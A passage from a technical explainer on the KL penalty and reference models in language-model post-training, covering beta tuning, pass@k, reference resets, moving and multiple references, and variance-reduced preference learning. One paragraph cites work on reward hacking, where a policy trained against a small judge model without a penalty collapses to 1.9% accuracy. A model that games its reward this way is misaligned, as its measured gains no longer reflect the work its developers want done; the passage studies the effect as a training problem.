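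A weak penalty doesn't reliably prevent unwanted drift either. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, despite its KL penalty. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding a reward for using one language, which slightly lowered performance. Mixing languages therefore seems to have helped slightly, and a small benefit is enough to outweigh a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

When Mistral's models mixed English, Chinese and Russian, it also solved the problem with a reward of 0.1 for staying in one language. Problems that developers can detect automatically are easier to fix this way than with the reference penalty, which also restrains every other change. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) takes a similar approach to hard-to-check hallucinations in models that handle images. It extends the DAPO method with a penalty that depends on verifiability, and removing this penalty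 lowered accuracy on one test by 7 to 12 points in three models. The reference penalty remains most useful for flaws that nobody has thought to measure.

### Is the base model a ceiling?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough tries. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

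Training can improve a model's pass@1 but worsen its pass@k at larger k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, reported this pattern in real models. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had only a few attempts per problem, but fewer when each had many. They concluded that the training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

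*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. In its simplified model, reasoning moves through a chain of states, and updates favor easy steps already likely under the base over hard ones. Under certain conditions, PPO and GRPO without KL regularization have strictly worse pass@k than an alternative method. This matches the earlier example, where the rare correct solution fell from 10% to 4%. The model has become worse at any other problem that only the rare method can solve.

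Mistral's results are mixed. A single attempt by Magistral Medium scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, while a majority vote over 64 attempts by its starting model scored 43.4%. Training therefore did more than make the model give its most common answers more consistently, though the starting model may already have reached the correct answers in a minority of attempts. The smaller model first learned to imitate Magistral Medium's solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised its single-attempt score from 65.4% to 70.7%, but its majority-vote score fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. That drop is two problems out of 30, and the majority-vote score on the 2025 contest didn't change.

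More recent measurements don't always show the curves crossing. In one comparison in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO scored 59.4% with one attempt, against 49.5% for the version labeled "vanilla", presumably the starting model. With 256 attempts the gap was wider, at 84.3% to 68.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The curves might still cross beyond 256 attempts, but on these problems training did more than make the model more reliable.

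A model can also gain new abilities from outside data. *Olmo 3* reports that its DPO stage raised pass@k on AIME problems, even though the answers became less varied. The preferred answers in that stage came from a stronger model, so they contained solutions the starting model might never have found. The anchor in DPO's loss evidently didn't prevent the improvement.

None of this evidence shows that the penalty limits what training can achieve. At β = 0.001, the regularized optimum can multiply the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so even an extremely rare solution could become the usual answer. The practical obstacle is finding that solution during training. If the base solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing from them. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 99.8% of groups contain no correct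 answer, with or without a penalty.

Developers often build this limit into their data. For one set of synthetic agent tasks, DeepSeek kept only the ones DeepSeek-V3.2 could solve at least once in 100 attempts. Mistral discarded problems that its grading model never solved in 16 tries. Mistral later repeated the filtering with a stronger model already trained with reinforcement learning, because the first model would probably have thrown out many hard but solvable problems.

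## How can the anchor be set or changed to keep the benefit and lose the bias?

A developer can weaken the penalty, change the reference model, or use the reference to get more information from each label. Weakening the penalty reduces inherited bias but lets through more reward errors. A better reference reduces bias without this drawback, but only on prompts where it is better than the old one. Getting more information from each label makes the reward more accurate, which does not remove any bias by itself but makes it less risky to weaken the penalty.

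### Holding the divergence at a target

A developer can set a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Recent controllers react faster. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% above a target of 0.03, and divides it by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below. It keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15, a range the controller can cross in five updates. *ClaHF* (2026) uses a controller of this kind to train text classifiers.

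*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, adjusts β with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in the error since the last step. The target divergence is 0.15 nats per token. If the divergence is 0.25, the current-error term alone raises β by 3% per step. *Pixelis* reports that the PID controller settles faster and overshoots less than a controller that uses only the current error.

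A controller makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. If every reward doubled, β would double too, and training would end at the same policy. But the bias stays, because the best policy at a given divergence is the regularized optimum for some β, so it has the same bias as a policy trained with that β fixed. The developer also still has to choose the target divergence.

These controllers also adjust in the opposite direction from the James–Stein estimate, which weakens its pull when the data are far from the anchor. A controller strengthens the pull whenever the reward would move the policy past the target, whether the reward reflects noise or a real flaw in the base. The target also stays the same however many labels the developer has. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyzed, the largest useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a target that suits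 10,000 comparisons would be too strict for a million.

### Choosing β by measured quality

The obvious alternative is to train with several values of β and keep the best model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the models' scores on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own.

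| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Output degenerated |

Earlier recipes for both models had used β = 0.1, so the usual anchor was too strong. But performance dropped sharply just below the best value. For Tulu, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 erased the gain, and halving it again ruined the model. Liu and colleagues found that a small β lets the probabilities of a few tokens change enormously, in some cases by a factor of about 22,000 on average. The marker that ends an answer lost the most probability, which made answers longer. Removing the reference from the loss gave Mistral a score of 12.8, with answers twice as long as those of the best DPO model.

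The right β also depends on how reliable the reward is. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.05). With a rule-based checker, the penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52% to 44% and made little difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the checker with a small language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. They had not tuned β for these tasks, so the loss with the checker might shrink at a lower value.

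Choosing β this way uses up human preference labels, which are already scarce. If one policy's answers are better by 0.1 in reward, people prefer them only 52.5% of the time, and a developer needs about 1,600 comparisons for that 2.5-point margin over chance to be twice its standard error. Testing four other values of β against a first one therefore takes about 6,400 labels, which could have been used to train the reward model. Old labels are a poor substitute, because Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's accuracy on recorded pairs and its win rate. Researchers often use a stronger model as the judge instead, but this tunes β to that model's preferences.

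If 1,600 labels are too few to distinguish two settings, the settings differ little, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. The sharp drop-off is the greater danger, and it is a reason to prefer the larger of two values that seem equally good.

Under the worst-case theory, β should fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so it halves when the number of labels quadruples. A developer can apply this rule without validation labels, but it doesn't give a starting value for β, and it fails once systematic errors dominate the reward.

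### Moving the reference during training

With a fixed reference, the penalty eventually balances the reward and training stalls. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how ProRL, a 2025 method for long training on checkable tasks, deals with this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer. The penalty drops to zero at each reset, so training can continue.

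The closed form shows what repeated resets do to the total pull.

1. The first stage ends at π₁, which is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β).
2. The second stage uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at a policy proportional to π₁ exp(r/β), and hence to π₀ exp(2r/β).
3. After k stages, the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(kr/β).

This is the regularized optimum for a penalty weight of β/k. In the chewing-gum example with β = 1, the share of answers that repeat the myth falls from 70% to 40%, 13%, 2.7% and 0.4% over four stages. The last figure matches the table's row for β = 0.25. Flaws that don't affect the reward keep the same odds through every stage, and errors in the reward grow just as they would with a lower β.

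Resets help more if each stage has a reward model trained on new labels. The final policy is proportional to π₀ exp((r₁ + … + r_k)/β), the same as a single run at β/k with the average of the k rewards. If the reward models' errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks like 1/√k. The reference has less influence with each batch of labels, like the prior in a Bayesian analysis. The effective penalty weight falls as 1/n, where n is the total number of labels, which is faster than the recommended 1/√n rate.

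### Do resets beat a lower β?

If training reached the optimum at each stage, resetting the anchor with an unchanged reward would have no advantage over using a lower β, but several experiments found an advantage.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, added reference updates to DPO, IPO and the related method KTO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update sets the reference at every step to a weighted average of the policy's weights, with share α, and the old reference's weights, with share 1 − α. They often used α = 0.6, which leaves only 1% of the original reference after five steps.

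They argue that the updates help because DPO almost stops learning from a pair once the policy separates its two answers well. A pair's effect is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the implied reward difference. This factor is 0.5 at the start but only 0.12 when m reaches 2. Copying the policy into the reference resets m to zero and returns the factor to 0.5. With frequent updates, however, little besides the length of training limits how far the policy moves.

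For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned only on example answers, hard updates raised DPO's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2 to 27.7. For the version that Meta had already tuned on preferences, the score rose only from 40.3 to 42.8. The plain DPO scores, 18.2 and 40.3, came from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated. Results for smaller Pythia models were less consistent. With 6.9 billion parameters, for example, DPO with soft updates won 35% of dialogue comparisons against plain DPO and lost 41%.

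They also tried a range of β values and plotted quality against divergence from the original model. The methods were about equal at small divergences, but at large ones quality declined less with updates than without. They conclude that lowering β is not enough to get the same result.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this question more directly. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, labeled the comparisons with a gold reward model, and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained models' summaries to the reference summaries.

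| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. A schedule that kept the original reference but used β/i in stage i, so that the ideal optimum was the same as with resets, did better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. In another comparison, runs with and without resets reached about the same proxy reward, as the closed form predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

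Their explanation is that when each stage continues after the reward has leveled off, the policy settles in a region where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. The reward model was also more accurate in such regions. The next stage starts from there, and a penalty keeps the policy nearby.

The advantage did not carry over to a second task. On general instructions, resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three model sizes, and an ordinary KL penalty scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Resets also did not help DPO in the summarization test, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains Gorbatovski and colleagues reported. So resets can beat a lower β, but nobody can yet predict when. They also require many more training steps.

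### A reference that follows the policy

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) makes the reference an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. After each step, the reference's weights become η times their old values plus 1 − η times the policy's weights.

Their equations show how the pull changes. Take one direction in weight space, with learning rate a, a constant reward gradient g, and sensitivity λ of the output probabilities. The distance between policy and reference settles at

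a g / (1 − η + aβλ),

and from then on the policy moves at each step by

a g × (1 − η) / (1 − η + aβλ).

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the policy stops moving. With η = 0.99 and aβλ = 0.01, it keeps moving at half its unpenalized speed. When η is below 1, the penalty slows training most in the directions that affect the output most, but it never holds the policy near the base. The process is stable only if aβλ stays below 1 + η in every direction.

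Compared with GRPO, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, accuracy on one test rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. The method also uses a new estimator of the KL divergence whose gradient is correct, unlike that of GRPO's usual estimator, so the moving reference may account for only part of these gains.

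### A stronger reference

The reference can be a different model from the one being trained. Liu and colleagues used two stronger models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.6 and 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model in training | Own copy as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
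| Tulu-2-7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped only when it was related to the model in training. Both Mistral models come from the same base, and Tulu comes from Llama 2. In the two successful pairings, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was a copy of the model itself. This fits the shrinkage calculation, in which a guess closer to the truth should get more weight.

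The gains are less impressive next to the references' own scores. Mistral-7B ended slightly below its new reference, so a developer who had that reference could have used it instead. Tulu remained far below Llama 3. One reason may be that DPO uses the reference only to compare the two recorded answers in each pair, so the stronger model's other capabilities don't affect the loss.

### Several references

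Using several references might cancel their individual flaws. Suppose the penalty is β times a weighted average of the divergences from K references, with weights α₁, …, α_K that sum to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum, which earlier work had only approximated.

1. Write G(y) for the product of the references' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight: G(y) = π₁(y)^α₁ × … × π_K(y)^α_K.
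2. Because the weights sum to 1, the average divergence equals Σ π(y) log[π(y)/G(y)].
3. Let F be the sum of G(y) over all answers, and let g = G/F. The average divergence is then KL(π, g) − log F.
4. F does not depend on π, so the penalty acts like one with the single reference g. The optimum is proportional to g(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The combined reference g is a normalized weighted geometric mean of the references, so its log-odds between two answers are the weighted average of their log-odds. If one reference favors a flawed answer by 9 to 1 and another favors the good answer by 9 to 1, equal weights give even odds. If both favor the flawed answer by 9 to 1, so does the combination. Adding references therefore averages out independent errors but leaves shared ones, as Boharon and Dar found for linear models.

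If a developer adds a second penalty without reducing the first, their weights add up, which can strengthen a flaw that both references share. In the earlier example with odds of 9 to 1 and a reward difference of 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 leaves the flawed answer with a 55% share. Adding a second penalty of 0.1 toward a reference with the same flaw raises that share to 77%.

The geometric mean also lets a single reference sharply lower an answer's probability, to zero if that reference never gives the answer. This helps when the answer is bad but hurts when it is correct. Suppose one reference gives the correct answer 90% of the time, the other gives it only 0.1% of the time, and both otherwise give the same wrong answer. With equal weights, the combination gives the correct answer just 9% of the time. Penalizing forward KL instead makes the combined reference an ordinary average, which here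 gives the correct answer 45% of the time.

With combined references, the shortfall on the regularized objective still falls like 1/n, and the bound on the reward lost relative to the regularized optimum still falls like 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the rated answers come from the combined reference, so it may not cover existing comparisons of answers from one base model.

Combining reference models has worked poorly so far. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 comparisons with seven references. They tried several ways to set the weights, including by each reference's accuracy on held-out comparisons. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone in ordinary DPO, beat every combination. On a second dataset, one combination did slightly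 better, and some others failed because of numerical errors. They suggest treating the reference as a check on coherence, much as ridge regression shrinks coefficients toward zero without assuming that zero is a good solution.

Their losses only approximated the geometric mean, and they measured how accurately the tuned model ranks recorded pairs. Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of generated answers, so the better scores that Liu and colleagues got with a well-matched reference are still evidence that the choice of reference matters.

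### Using the reference to reduce noise

The reference can also help without pulling the policy toward it, because the developer knows how it generates answers. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average rating of the base model's answers and has 100 ratings, each of a different answer. Answers vary in quality with variance 3, and ratings add noise with variance 1, so the plain average has a variance of 0.04. If a second model can predict ratings, the developer can subtract its average prediction for the 100 rated answers and add its average prediction for a huge number of new, unrated answers from the base. If the predictions are perfect, the variation due to which answers were rated cancels out, and the variance drops to 0.01. If they are imperfect, less of that variation cancels, but the estimate stays unbiased.

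Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply this idea to preference learning. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a flexible auxiliary model of people's preferences. It then fits the simpler main model by minimizing

loss on the human labels − loss the auxiliary model expects on the same pairs + loss it expects on new pairs from the reference.

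If the reference generated the recorded pairs, the last two terms cancel on average. The method works with DPO's loss or with a separate reward model.

The main theorem shows that VRPO's extra terms lower the variance of the fitted parameters by an amount of order 1/n, provided that the reference is known and the auxiliary model becomes accurate as data grow. This reduces the variance by a constant factor but does not make it shrink at a faster rate. The first-order gain vanishes if the main model can represent people's preferences exactly, because the choice of pairs then does not shift the expected gradient at the true parameters. It also vanishes if the reference always gives the same answer. VRPO therefore helps when the main model is too simple, for instance because real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption.

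In that case a bias remains. VRPO reduces the loss of true reward due to variance, but not the loss due to the main model's simplicity. The usual KL penalty also stays in the objective, so the inherited bias is the same for a given β. But a less noisy reward allows a weaker penalty. Under the earlier lower bound on true reward, the best β for a policy at a given divergence is proportional to the size of the reward's errors. Halving the errors would therefore justify halving β, which also halves the limit β log(1/ρ) on the bias.

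Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o-mini chose VRPO's answers over DPO's 77% to 81% of the time. Their loss function differed from standard DPO's, but DPO did worse with it, so the loss doesn't explain the gain. The auxiliary model might explain it. The recorded answers came from other models, and the reference only approximated their source, so the extra terms don't cancel exactly and the main model learns partly from the auxiliary model's predicted preferences. On Reddit summaries the gains were modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a reference trained only on the summaries people preferred.

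### The remedies on one example

Suppose two prompts each have a flawed answer and a good answer whose true reward is 0.2 higher. On the first prompt, the base favors the flawed answer by 9 to 1 and the learned reward is correct, so the anchor hurts. On the second, the base favors the good answer by 9 to 1, but noisy labels make the learned reward 0.1 higher for the flawed answer, so the anchor helps.

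| Remedy | Flawed share where the base is wrong | Flawed share where the reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0.1) | 55% | 23% |
| β = 0.05 | 14% | 45% |
| One reset at β = 0.1, same reward | 14% | 45% |
| One reset at β = 0.1, new labels that give the correct gap | 14% | 4% |
| Second reference with the opposite flaw on the first prompt | 12% | 23% |
| Second reference with the same flaws | 55% | 23% |
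| Reward error halved, β = 0.1 | 55% | 6% |
| Reward error halved, β = 0.05 | 14% | 4% |

If both prompts are equally common, the best single β is about 0.05, which lowers the average share of flawed answers from 39% to 30%. To find this value, the developer would need true-reward labels on both prompts. A controller can't do better, since it also ends at a single β.

A second reference with the opposite flaw does better, at about 18%, because it corrects the first prompt without weakening the protection on the second. A single stronger reference with even odds on the first prompt would give the same result. But a developer who doesn't know where the base is wrong can't easily tell whether a second reference has the opposite flaw or the same one.

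New labels bring the average down to 9%. The reset adds nothing in this idealized example, because a single run on both sets of labels at β = 0.05 gives the same policy. Halving the reward error at β = 0.05 does equally well without new labels. VRPO could halve the error only if most of it came from chance in which pairs people rated, because VRPO can't remove noise in the labels themselves.
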